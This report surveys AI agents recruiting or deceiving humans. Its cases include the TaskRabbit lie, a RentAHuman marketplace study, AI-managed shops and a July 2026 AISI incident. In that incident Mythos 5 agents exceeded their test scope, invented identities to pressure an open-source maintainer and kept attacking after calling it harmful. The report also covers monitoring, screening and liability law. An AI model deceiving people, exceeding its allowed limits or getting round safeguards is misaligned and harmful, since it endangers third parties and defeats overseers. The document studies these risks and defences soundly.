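ARC Evals soon stopped giving agents this kind of help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), humans changed an agent's behaviour only to get past its refusals, and did not help when it got stuck. The TaskRabbit test was a single run with an early model. It shows that the model could invent a convenient lie when somebody questioned it, but not that it could have hired anyone without a researcher's help.

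### A marketplace built for agents

AI agents can now hire people without a researcher operating the website for them. RentAHuman, a task marketplace for AI agents launched in February 2026, lets software post jobs directly. A program can use an access key issued by the site or connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI systems to outside tools. Within two weeks of launch, the site claimed 539,000 registered workers.

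Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job postings publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through programmatic channels, 52 with access keys and 47 through MCP. People or programs using the ordinary website posted the other 204. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each.

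They sorted the postings they considered abusive into six classes:

| Class of abuse | Postings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as a software engineer in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier, with the location recorded |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 people |
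| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

These add up to 35 postings, but the study counts 51 abusive ones when it tests screening rules. The abusive share is therefore 12% or 17%. Earlier research cited by Mehta and Deshkumar found a higher share, about 30% of jobs, on Freelancer.com, an older marketplace run for humans.

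Some of the reconnaissance postings also look harmless. Seven came from an automated system and asked people to phone a public library and report its opening hours. Another, from an account called "Clawdia", asked someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that the same arrangement could serve a worse purpose without the worker noticing any difference, since a burglar might also want to know when a building closes. That is a reasonable concern about what the site makes possible, but it isn't evidence that anybody was planning a burglary. The risk is easier to see in another posting, which asked someone to find and approach a named person in San Francisco.

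### Who posted the jobs, and who did them

A posting from a programmatic channel may not come from an autonomous AI. A person can write a short program that posts 20 jobs, or can check each job before having a chatbot post it. A bot can also post through the ordinary website and pass for a human. The site's labels don't help tell people from bots, because they list the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including every one from a programmatic channel.

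Mehta and Deshkumar looked for signs of automation instead. One MCP account, which went by "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times, posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Other accounts reused the same wording or asked for results to be sent to an address where only a program on the poster's own computer could receive them. These are good signs that software submitted the jobs, but either software or a person could have thought of them.

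The postings that look most like an agent's own idea are odd rather than sinister. An account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." Another account, apparently a programming assistant, posted seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar count misaligned agents as "partially observed" based on cases like these, though they concede that a human may have been behind them. The label seems too strong, since neither a drink delivery nor a request for design work shows an agent pursuing an aim its user did not intend.

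Workers were plentiful. The study reports 50,953 applications, but its breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953, so one of the figures must be wrong. An offer of $15 to open email and telephone accounts, which Mehta and Deshkumar classed as fraud, attracted 87 applications from 841 views. That is about one application for every ten views, at least as high as the site's average whichever total is used. The task did not seem to put people off, although applying is free and some applicants might have backed out later.

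Few of the jobs were filled, apparently 295 of the 12,049 places on offer, or about 2.4%. Two-thirds of the filled places were in nine postings, mostly for social media campaigns. According to the study's text, 295 is the number of postings, out of 303, that had been at least partly filled, but this cannot be right, because 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled.

Some people may have done the work without being accepted for the job. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid the researcher. The researchers suspect this was common, because 35 of the 37 postings marked "completed" had no filled places. But requesters may have closed some of those postings after finding nobody suitable, and one unpaid test is not enough to estimate how often workers were cheated.

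The study shows that software can advertise odd jobs cheaply and that many people will apply. It does not track any job from an agent's decision to a finished physical act.

### A shop and a café with an AI manager

Two businesses set up by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real operations, provide that missing link. In San Francisco, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company told Luna to start a shop there and run it profitably, and gave it a $100,000 budget, a payment card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a muralist.

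Luna also hired two full-time workers, after advertising on large job sites and holding short telephone interviews. It admitted to being an AI when candidates asked, but did not always volunteer this, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* says that Luna did not mention it when it judged that candidates might otherwise turn the job down. Like the TaskRabbit lie, this hid the fact that an AI was asking in order to get a person's help, though Luna's candidates could find out by asking.

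The workers also had protections that a stranger hired online would lack. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Their willingness to work for Luna is good evidence that people will take instructions from an AI when a company backs it, but weaker evidence that they would do so for an anonymous client.

It is hard to verify how independently Luna runs the shop. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in the agent's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults a human "Board" when stuck. The post was a reply to sceptics, one of whom had asked for logs separating the agent's decisions from the humans'.

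Luna's early results were poor, with about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in sales, according to Particle.news. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), says Luna lied about what it had done in the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. An AI wrote that summary, so its claims need better confirmation.

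Luna was also slow to deal with bad work. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged more training. When Andon Labs asked it to compare the attendance records with the shop's rules, it first proposed another formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. A planner this patient could keep someone on a dull job for a long time, but such frequent lateness would soon have ruined a plan that needed several people to arrive at the right moment.

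At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona made mistakes that the staff could see at once. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

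In an honest business, such mistakes cost a little money and amuse the customers. They would be more dangerous to a planner trying to hide something, because workers who correct their manager every day have learned to examine its orders. Mona's staff also had time together and a good view of the whole operation, which a courier usually lacks.

### Hannah Fry's agent

The British mathematician Hannah Fry gave an agent a credit card and supervised it much less closely. She released a video about it in May 2026, according to *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026). Her team built the agent with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and it named itself Cass, short for Cassandra.

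Cass was good at writing to people. *A Postscript about Claude Mythos* describes how Cass complained to the local council about potholes and contacted a member of parliament within seconds. When Fry's team asked it to start a business, it designed novelty mugs, opened an online shop and emailed a journalist at The Guardian to promote them. Nobody seems to have told it to approach the journalist, so it showed initiative, though no more than any small business might.

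Cass failed to complete a purchase of paperclips and ran up more than $100 in charges for the underlying AI model. De Boer writes in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* that a caller tricked Cass into revealing passwords, which Claw Times says ended up on a public website. Fry, quoted in PulseAugur's *AI agent with credit card fails, leaks passwords, and wastes money*, said Cass made no money and was in many ways "a disaster".

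In Grimes's model of conspiracies, the danger comes from people who know the secret. The leak points to another risk, that a suspicious executor might get an AI planner to reveal the whole plan by asking the right questions. Newer or better protected agents may be harder to fool than Cass, but if a planner has to talk to dozens of strangers, any of them could try to fool it.

### The July 2026 incident

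A few months after Cass tried to sell mugs, an agent tried to trick people into doing something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents acted on the real internet against people or organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

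In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent had wrongly concluded that this would get it into the simulated network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had also found in records inside the test.

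The agent needed someone to approve the code change. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them. If that maintainer had accepted the code as an ordinary improvement, they would have unwittingly carried out a plan made by an AI that nobody had told to deceive anyone.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent edited the code to make it look harmless and claimed the dangerous part had been left over from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as someone who had reviewed the change independently and would find it useful. Demir later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI and that the two accounts had made him doubt his conclusion.

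He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help assess it, and confirmed he was right. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm, though it said that in several cases the difference between failure and success had been small and had depended on human vigilance.

The fake reviewer influenced Demir much as the fake colleagues on the Arup video call influenced the employee in Hong Kong, by making it look as though several people agreed. Demir recovered because he had something he could test. Programmers also expect to examine strangers' code before accepting it, whereas nobody expects a courier to open the parcels. The attempt therefore failed in a setting where deception was unusually difficult.

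### How much the test itself contributed

AISI had tested the agents under unusual conditions, deliberately giving them open internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the right instructions.

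Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, so that rate shouldn't be read as the chance that a fresh agent would take such actions, even under the same conditions. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. This is a small real example of the cooperation between copies that Karnofsky assumes in his takeover scenario. But agents did not always cooperate; according to TechSpot, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into an account another agent had created.

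AISI also could not tell at first whether the agent understood that the people were real. The agent's reasoning sometimes suggested that it knew and sometimes that it thought they were part of the exercise. This matters more for judging the model than for judging the danger to the people it targeted, since malicious code does the same damage even if its sender thinks it is part of an exercise.

AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested what Mythos 5 would do when given evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. On long tasks, agents periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added the evidence, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated version of the internet, where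 it could not hurt anybody.

After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking, and did so in every sample even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So a model's answer to a question about harm does not reliably predict what it will do in the middle of a difficult task.

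The internet in these replays really was simulated, so a model may have ignored the warnings because it recognised the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that this makes the results harder to interpret, and they left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. But in the original incident the people were real, and Mythos 5 had bad reasons for thinking otherwise. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file that human programmers commonly keep for their AI assistants. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever belief lets it continue.

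Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. The researchers think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected someone was testing its alignment.

Mythos 5 looks more unusual in Anthropic's own replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The two sets of results may be compatible, because AISI started its replays when the malicious code was almost ready to submit. If Anthropic started earlier, other models may seldom begin such an attack but often finish one already under way. AISI has agreed to share the transcripts with METR, which will review the incident independently.

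### Money, identities and judgement

The experimenters supplied most of the money the agents used. ARC Evals provided $250, Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, and Fry gave Cass a credit card. Cass did not earn back what it spent, and neither did Luna in its early weeks. An agent that had to fund a plan by running an honest business would have achieved little. But at RentAHuman's median pay, Luna's budget would cover 4,000 small jobs, so a planner with a human backer or stolen funds could afford many attempts.

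Agents have become better at creating identities. In 2023 the testers had to give GPT-4 a name and an account. In 2026 Mythos 5 invented several people, gave them accounts and had one vouch for another. It kept this up for at most four days before AISI shut it down, far less time than the handlers in the Kim Jong-nam case spent on two women.

The agents were much worse at judging the physical world and connecting related facts than they were at writing. Mona did not connect the eggs with the missing stove. Mythos 5 worked hard to deceive a maintainer whose approval could not have got it into the target network. A plan based on such a mistake can still hurt people, as the allegations in the Gavalas case also suggest, but it is unlikely to achieve its purpose if that requires getting many steps right.

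The agents did best with people doing ordinary things for ordinary reasons, such as solving a puzzle for $20 or applying for a job in a shop. No agent in these cases got a person to carry out a seriously harmful physical act. That record may be incomplete, because successful attempts could have gone unnoticed. AISI discovered the July attacks through a general security alert about unusual network traffic, and it is now reviewing its earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

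## What could stop such a plan, and who answers for it in law

In July 2026, a maintainer rejected an AI agent's malicious code because a student had tested it. A plan that used people to cause physical harm would give others similar chances to stop it. The planner might need an AI model, an account, a way to pay, a place to find workers, a dangerous material and somebody to carry out the last step, and someone could check each of these. If five independent checks each stopped one plan in five, together they would stop about two-thirds of plans (1 − 0.8⁵). Real checks are not independent, though, because a job that looks routine enough to get past a marketplace will probably look routine to the bank and the courier too.

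### Refusals and monitoring by AI developers

If the planner is an AI agent running on its developer's servers, the developer can see more of the plan than anyone else. The agent's records may show every job it posted and why, while a courier sees only a parcel. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor for harmful use that gets past the refusals.

The safeguards meant to make chatbots refuse harmful requests often fail. Krook cites a 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, in which researchers posed as people planning violent attacks and asked ten chatbots about locations and weapons. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Krook also describes how Chinese hackers got Anthropic's Claude past its safeguards in 2025 and used it against about thirty organisations. Anthropic identified the campaign, so monitoring can detect misuse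 that refusals don't prevent, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded. A criminal who runs an openly available model on his own computer avoids this monitoring.

Some developers also promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a threshold. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), introduced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company could then use further safety training, monitoring and user verification, and would release the model only if an internal body judged the remaining risk acceptable. The company still calls the threshold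 exploratory.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. AI models tried to influence participants' simulated investments and choice of dietary supplements, and were most manipulative when the researchers told them to be. They were least effective on health. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a model's results with investors are a poor guide to whether it could direct a courier. The researchers had not yet studied how audio, video or an AI agent's ability to act would affect the results.

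The threshold is also a poor fit for the danger of people unknowingly carrying out an AI's plan. It covers people who misuse a model, but not a misaligned AI that manipulates people for its own ends. For misalignment, Google DeepMind looks for models that understand their situation well enough to get around basic oversight, which is a different ability from getting strangers to do things. Persuading someone to run an ordinary errand may also require no such manipulation, so a model could be good at it and still stay below the threshold.

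When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, it can consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. This makes sense for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful would set the standard for the rest. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter Frontier Risk, judged the April update an improvement overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

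### OpenAI's change of mind on persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the highest danger level was a model persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests. That was closer to the ability a planner needs than the ability to change opinions alone.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, without saying which ones it failed, and that many of the problems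 needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi replied that the need for action by society does not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

But OpenAI still studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". The argument for an AI without a body depends on almost exactly this ability. OpenAI has set no danger level for it, but if a model has high abilities in a tracked area such as cybersecurity, the company must report on its safeguards against misalignment. That requirement now matters in practice, because OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the most dangerous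 level of cyber ability in its Astra model.

In 2026 OpenAI also covered manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules. Its definition of manipulation focuses on influence operations, election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion. The framework describes three levels of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may handle better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may be right about an AI that hires couriers, because a persuasion test would miss an ordinary request that looks suspicious only alongside the AI's other requests. Monitors would still have to recognise one dangerous set of errands among many harmless ones.

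### Accounts and payments

A planner that hires people needs an account and a way to pay. Identity checks can tie both to a real person, whom the police can question. The checks also make it slower to open accounts in bulk.

Identity checks work only if people refuse to lend their names, and some people will lend theirs for little money. Mehta and Deshkumar found a posting on RentAHuman that offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Other postings offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who would register with an exchange and pass its identity check. Nobody knows how many applicants went through with it, but if these prices are typical, the checks add little to the cost of a plan. They do add another person who might talk, and the police would have that person's name.

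Cruder checks can exclude honest people without making anyone safer. Blocking a whole country, for example, does not help a marketplace learn what its clients want done. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer describes signing up for RentAHuman and learning during registration that its jobs were not available in Iran, though the site cited no law.

Some researchers want every AI agent to have an identifier linked to a human owner. If an agent posted a suspicious job, the marketplace could contact the owner. A criminal could register under someone else's name, but a user whose agent had gone wrong would usually want to stop it. Identifiers might therefore work better against a misaligned AI than against a criminal, unless the AI could open its own accounts, as the agent in the July incident did under invented names.

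### Screening jobs on a marketplace

A marketplace can also check its postings for signs of abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for this and applied them to the 303 RentAHuman postings. Some postings triggered more than one rule.

| What the rule looked for | Postings flagged | Judged abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Shared logins | 4 | 4 |
| Payment or contact outside the site | 18 | 18 |
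| Help with login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Many places at low pay | 35 | 34 |
| Following social media accounts | 5 | 5 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

The rules raised only one false alarm among 252 harmless postings, but the test was easier than it looks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same postings, so they already knew what the rules had to catch. The rules also affected the labels, because two borderline postings were confirmed as abusive only when the researchers rechecked them after a rule had caught them. They did not count obvious spam or test postings as false alarms either. A fairer test would apply the rules to postings from a later month.

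Even if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a site with a million harmless postings would get about 4,000 false alarms. The more serious problem is the kind of abuse the rules catch. Two-thirds of the abusive postings offered many places at low pay, as a client does when buying 500 social media followers. A planner that needed one courier would offer one place at a normal fee. The request for a cold drink in Barcelona would probably not have triggered any of the rules, and neither would a far more dangerous delivery worded similarly. Mehta and Deshkumar call the rules a minimum, which a sophisticated client could get around.

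A person could read the postings that matter most, which are those that require a worker to go to a particular place. Few of the 303 postings did (14 according to the study's count, about 25 according to its percentage). They appeared over about two weeks, so one employee could have asked each of those clients what the job was for. This would cost much more on a larger site, and a client could lie, but the lie would be on record if something went wrong.

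### Suppliers of dangerous goods

Screening is stronger when the supplier can examine the dangerous thing itself. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. A planner can give its executor a false story about an order, but the story does not change the sequence, so DNA screening is harder to evade than a marketplace rule that depends on how a job is worded. This screening also matters more as AI improves, and OpenAI already tests whether its models can use tools to order the materials for a biological weapon online.

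A company that does not screen its orders can undermine the screening done by others, and each company sees only its own sales. Customer checks also depend on the customer's honesty, and even an honest executor at a real laboratory would vouch for an order if deceived about its purpose.

The American government's 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, so it did not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. Rules that apply only to some buyers, or that companies can ignore, offer less protection against people who seek out a careless supplier.

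### Checks by the executor

The executor is often the last person who could stop the plan. The simplest check is to confirm the request through a second channel, for example by calling the supposed client on a number found independently. Arup's employee checked only after sending the money. In the trial of AI telephone calls, many people protected the password by trying to move the request to a colleague or to email.

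The executor has to choose the second channel himself, because a planner can supply a false one, as the agent did in July when it invented a reviewer. A hired courier may have no other channel, because his only contact details came from the client.

Having someone to consult would help the worker more. Most of the nurses who knew the drug and could talk to colleagues refused to give the overdose. A marketplace could give its workers a similar chance to talk by staffing a phone line for questions about jobs that seem odd. The person answering would need to see the client's other postings, because a single errand might look harmless to both the worker and the adviser.

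Telling workers that the requester is an AI is a weaker protection. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to require such labels, along with warnings on risky types of job and a rule against closing a job without paying or formally rejecting the worker. The European Union's AI Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. But in the Polish experiment on tedious work, people obeyed a robot only a little less often than a human. If a label reduced compliance by the same proportion, from 5% to 4.2%, and one person in a thousand reported the approach, a plan's chance of filling all ten of its roles would fall only from 82% to 79%. A label would help more if it also led people to report odd requests, but workers on a site built for AI clients already expect the client to be an AI.

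### The innocent agent

If every check fails, a court may have to decide who is responsible. In English law, which Krook mainly discusses, someone who commits a crime through a person who lacks the guilty knowledge it requires is guilty as if he had done it himself. Suppose a man hands a courier a bomb, says the parcel contains printer ink, and the bomb kills someone after the courier delivers it. The man is guilty of murder. The courier is an innocent agent because he did not know what he was carrying and did not mean to hurt anyone.

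Krook's example is the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer. John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, and his wife was not guilty because she did not know the apple was poisoned. The case is an awkward example because Saunders meant to kill his wife, not to use her to kill someone else.

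The judges held that Archer, who had helped plan the poisoning, was not an accessory to the child's murder because he had agreed only to help kill the wife. Krook does not mention this ruling, but a criminal whose AI agent committed a different crime from the one he requested might make a similar argument.

The doctrine of innocent agency moves the blame from the executor to whoever used them, so it requires a guilty person behind the act. An AI system cannot be that person, because the law does not treat it as a person or recognise it as having a guilty mind. If a misaligned AI sent the parcel on its own initiative and the courier suspected nothing, there might be nobody to convict of murder. Encouragement raises the same problem. Krook points out that a few approving words can make a human an accessory to a crime. A person who had told Jaswant Singh Chail what his chatbot told him would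 therefore probably have been guilty, but the chatbot could not be.

### When an executor suspects something

Someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they know at least its "essential matters", in the words of a 1950 English case that Krook quotes. A driver who knows he is taking a man to rob a bank can therefore be guilty without knowing who planned the robbery.

Deliberately not asking can also make someone guilty. Courts in Britain and the United States often treat people who shut their eyes to an obvious truth as if they knew it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that carelessness is not enough, because the person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

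Under that test, a courier who delivers a parcel despite a vague bad feeling about it would probably still be an innocent agent, but one who smells petrol, thinks the parcel is probably a firebomb and tells the client not to explain would not be. The recruits in the reshipping scams are harder to judge because they had seen warning signs, but many may never have concluded that the goods were probably stolen.

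Prosecutors also have to prove what the executor knew, and in the Stuttgart trial they failed to do so for two of the three men. Keeping executors ignorant therefore protects them from conviction and leaves them with little to tell the police about the planner.

The rule gives a worker some reason to ask questions. If he asks what is in the parcel and gets a believable lie, he has a better defence than if he had avoided asking. But he will still deliver the parcel, so asking protects the victim only if the lie is unconvincing or he checks it.

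### Krook's scenarios

Krook describes three scenarios. In the first, a user who doesn't want a crime committed tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to establish a company and organise meetings. In the second, the user hides behind a shell company or a disguised internet connection, so nobody can tell whether the agent followed its instructions or exceeded them. In the third, several agents give work to one another and to several people, and each person learns only what they need for their own part, as in the separate cells of a terrorist group.

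He later adds two cases, one in which a known user gets around a model's safeguards to commit a crime, and one in which a group of users may each know only part of the plan. He reaches these conclusions about liability:

| Scenario | User | Developer | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| Known user wants a crime | Liable | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
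| Unknown user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents and executors | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook also counts the AI agent, which is never liable, giving 20 combinations of scenario and party. By his count, the party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten, and is not liable in nine. These figures overstate the gap, because five of the nine are the AI agent, and a court that can convict the user who ordered a crime does not need to convict the software as well. The number of scenarios in which everyone could escape liability is more informative. On Krook's analysis, this could happen in four of the five, but only if the executors were ignorant and, where there were several users or agents, no user had intended a crime.

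Failing to identify the user is also a different problem from having no law to charge him under. Someone who orders a killing under a false name is already guilty of murder, and a new offence would not help the police find him, though better records might. Krook is right, however, that the executors could be the only people the police could identify, and that this would put pressure on prosecutors to charge them.

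His account of English law also seems out of date on two points. He writes that a user who foresaw a further crime as a possible outcome could be liable for it, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence that the user intended to help with the further crime, so the gap is wider than Krook suggests for users who knew their agent might go too far. He also writes that helpers are generally immune if the crime never happens, but the Serious Crime Act 2007 made it an offence to help or encourage a crime, with the necessary intention or belief, even if nobody commits it. Police can therefore charge a knowing executor before anybody is hurt.

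The JURIST article describes a similar gap, using the example of a user who asks an AI agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent hires one worker to note when the target leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to see which car is parked outside. None of the workers knows what the others are doing. A court might therefore be unable to convict any of them, but the user knew the purpose of the information and could be prosecuted if found. The article's stronger point is that an agent can produce an unlawful instruction that its user never wrote and could not have predicted.

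Such instructions are becoming easier to predict. Krook expects courts to find more harms foreseeable as people learn how AI agents go wrong. Anyone who gave a powerful agent open internet access and a difficult goal after the July incident would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to deceive strangers.

### Who should pay for the harm

Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so they could be guilty without intending harm or being careless. He compares an AI agent to a dangerous animal, whose keeper in English law can be liable for the damage if it escapes. The comparison is fair in that a user decides whether to give the agent money and accounts. But an ordinary user has no way to examine a model that its developer calls safe, so its danger is harder to see than a tiger's.

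He also proposes a crime of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. This would let police act against someone like the criminal user in his scenarios before a plan went ahead. As he acknowledges, it could also catch researchers who bypass safeguards to find weaknesses, so the offence would need an exception for them.

Krook proposes strict liability for executors in his introduction and conclusion, but in the part of his paper about them he argues only for a duty to take reasonable care. A worker who asked sensible questions and got convincing lies would have met that duty, but could still be guilty under strict liability.

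The argument for strict liability, the harsher rule, is that fear of punishment could make people ask more questions and report more requests. If the share who reported a request rose from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the chance of filling ten roles would fall from 82% to 16%, using the same assumptions as before. No other safeguard described here offers a bigger reduction. But this one depends on a tenfold increase in reporting, and strict liability might discourage reports from people who had already started work. A courier who realised on Tuesday what he had delivered on Monday would be confessing to a crime if he rang the police, so he might keep quiet and Wednesday's delivery would go ahead.

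Strict liability would also fall hardest on people the planner had chosen because they were easy to deceive. Many would be poor, and all would be easier to find than a planner with a false name. A duty to make reasonable checks, with protection for anyone who reported promptly, would keep most of the incentive to ask questions without punishing people for being lied to. The duty would need to be modest, since nobody can expect a courier to investigate every client.

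The case for strict liability is stronger against developers. Krook compares them to chemical companies, which can be liable for pollution even if they weren't careless. He would apply strict liability to harms that threaten society as a whole. He would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems, so that poor testing could count as recklessness even if no employee was reckless. Developers have more money than a courier and can see more of the plan, so liability gives them a reason to look for signs of one. But if they had to pay for every crime by users who broke good safeguards, they might stop offering useful tools. Krook would excuse them only when the user's method of breaking the safeguards was sophisticated, so courts would have to decide which methods qualify.

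He rejects punishing AI agents themselves. If a court banned one copy, the user could open another, and a ban on the whole model would affect every other user.

New rules for developers mostly require them to prepare for harm and report it, and leave open who is guilty when it happens. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In a document written partly to comply with the act, OpenAI includes among these risks a model acting autonomously in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A misaligned AI that hired unwitting people to kill someone would fit that description, although a single killing would fall short of the 50 deaths OpenAI gives as an example of severe harm. The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death may clarify what a developer owes people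 when its chatbot sends a user on a dangerous errand, but because it is a civil case, it can lead to damages but cannot convict anyone.

Krook's tables also leave out the marketplace, which takes the job from the client and passes it to the worker. The JURIST article raises the concern that the marketplace's terms of service could disclaim responsibility for what agents post. Such terms might defeat a claim by a worker who had agreed to them, but they would be a much weaker defence against a claim by the person the parcel injured, who had never used the site.
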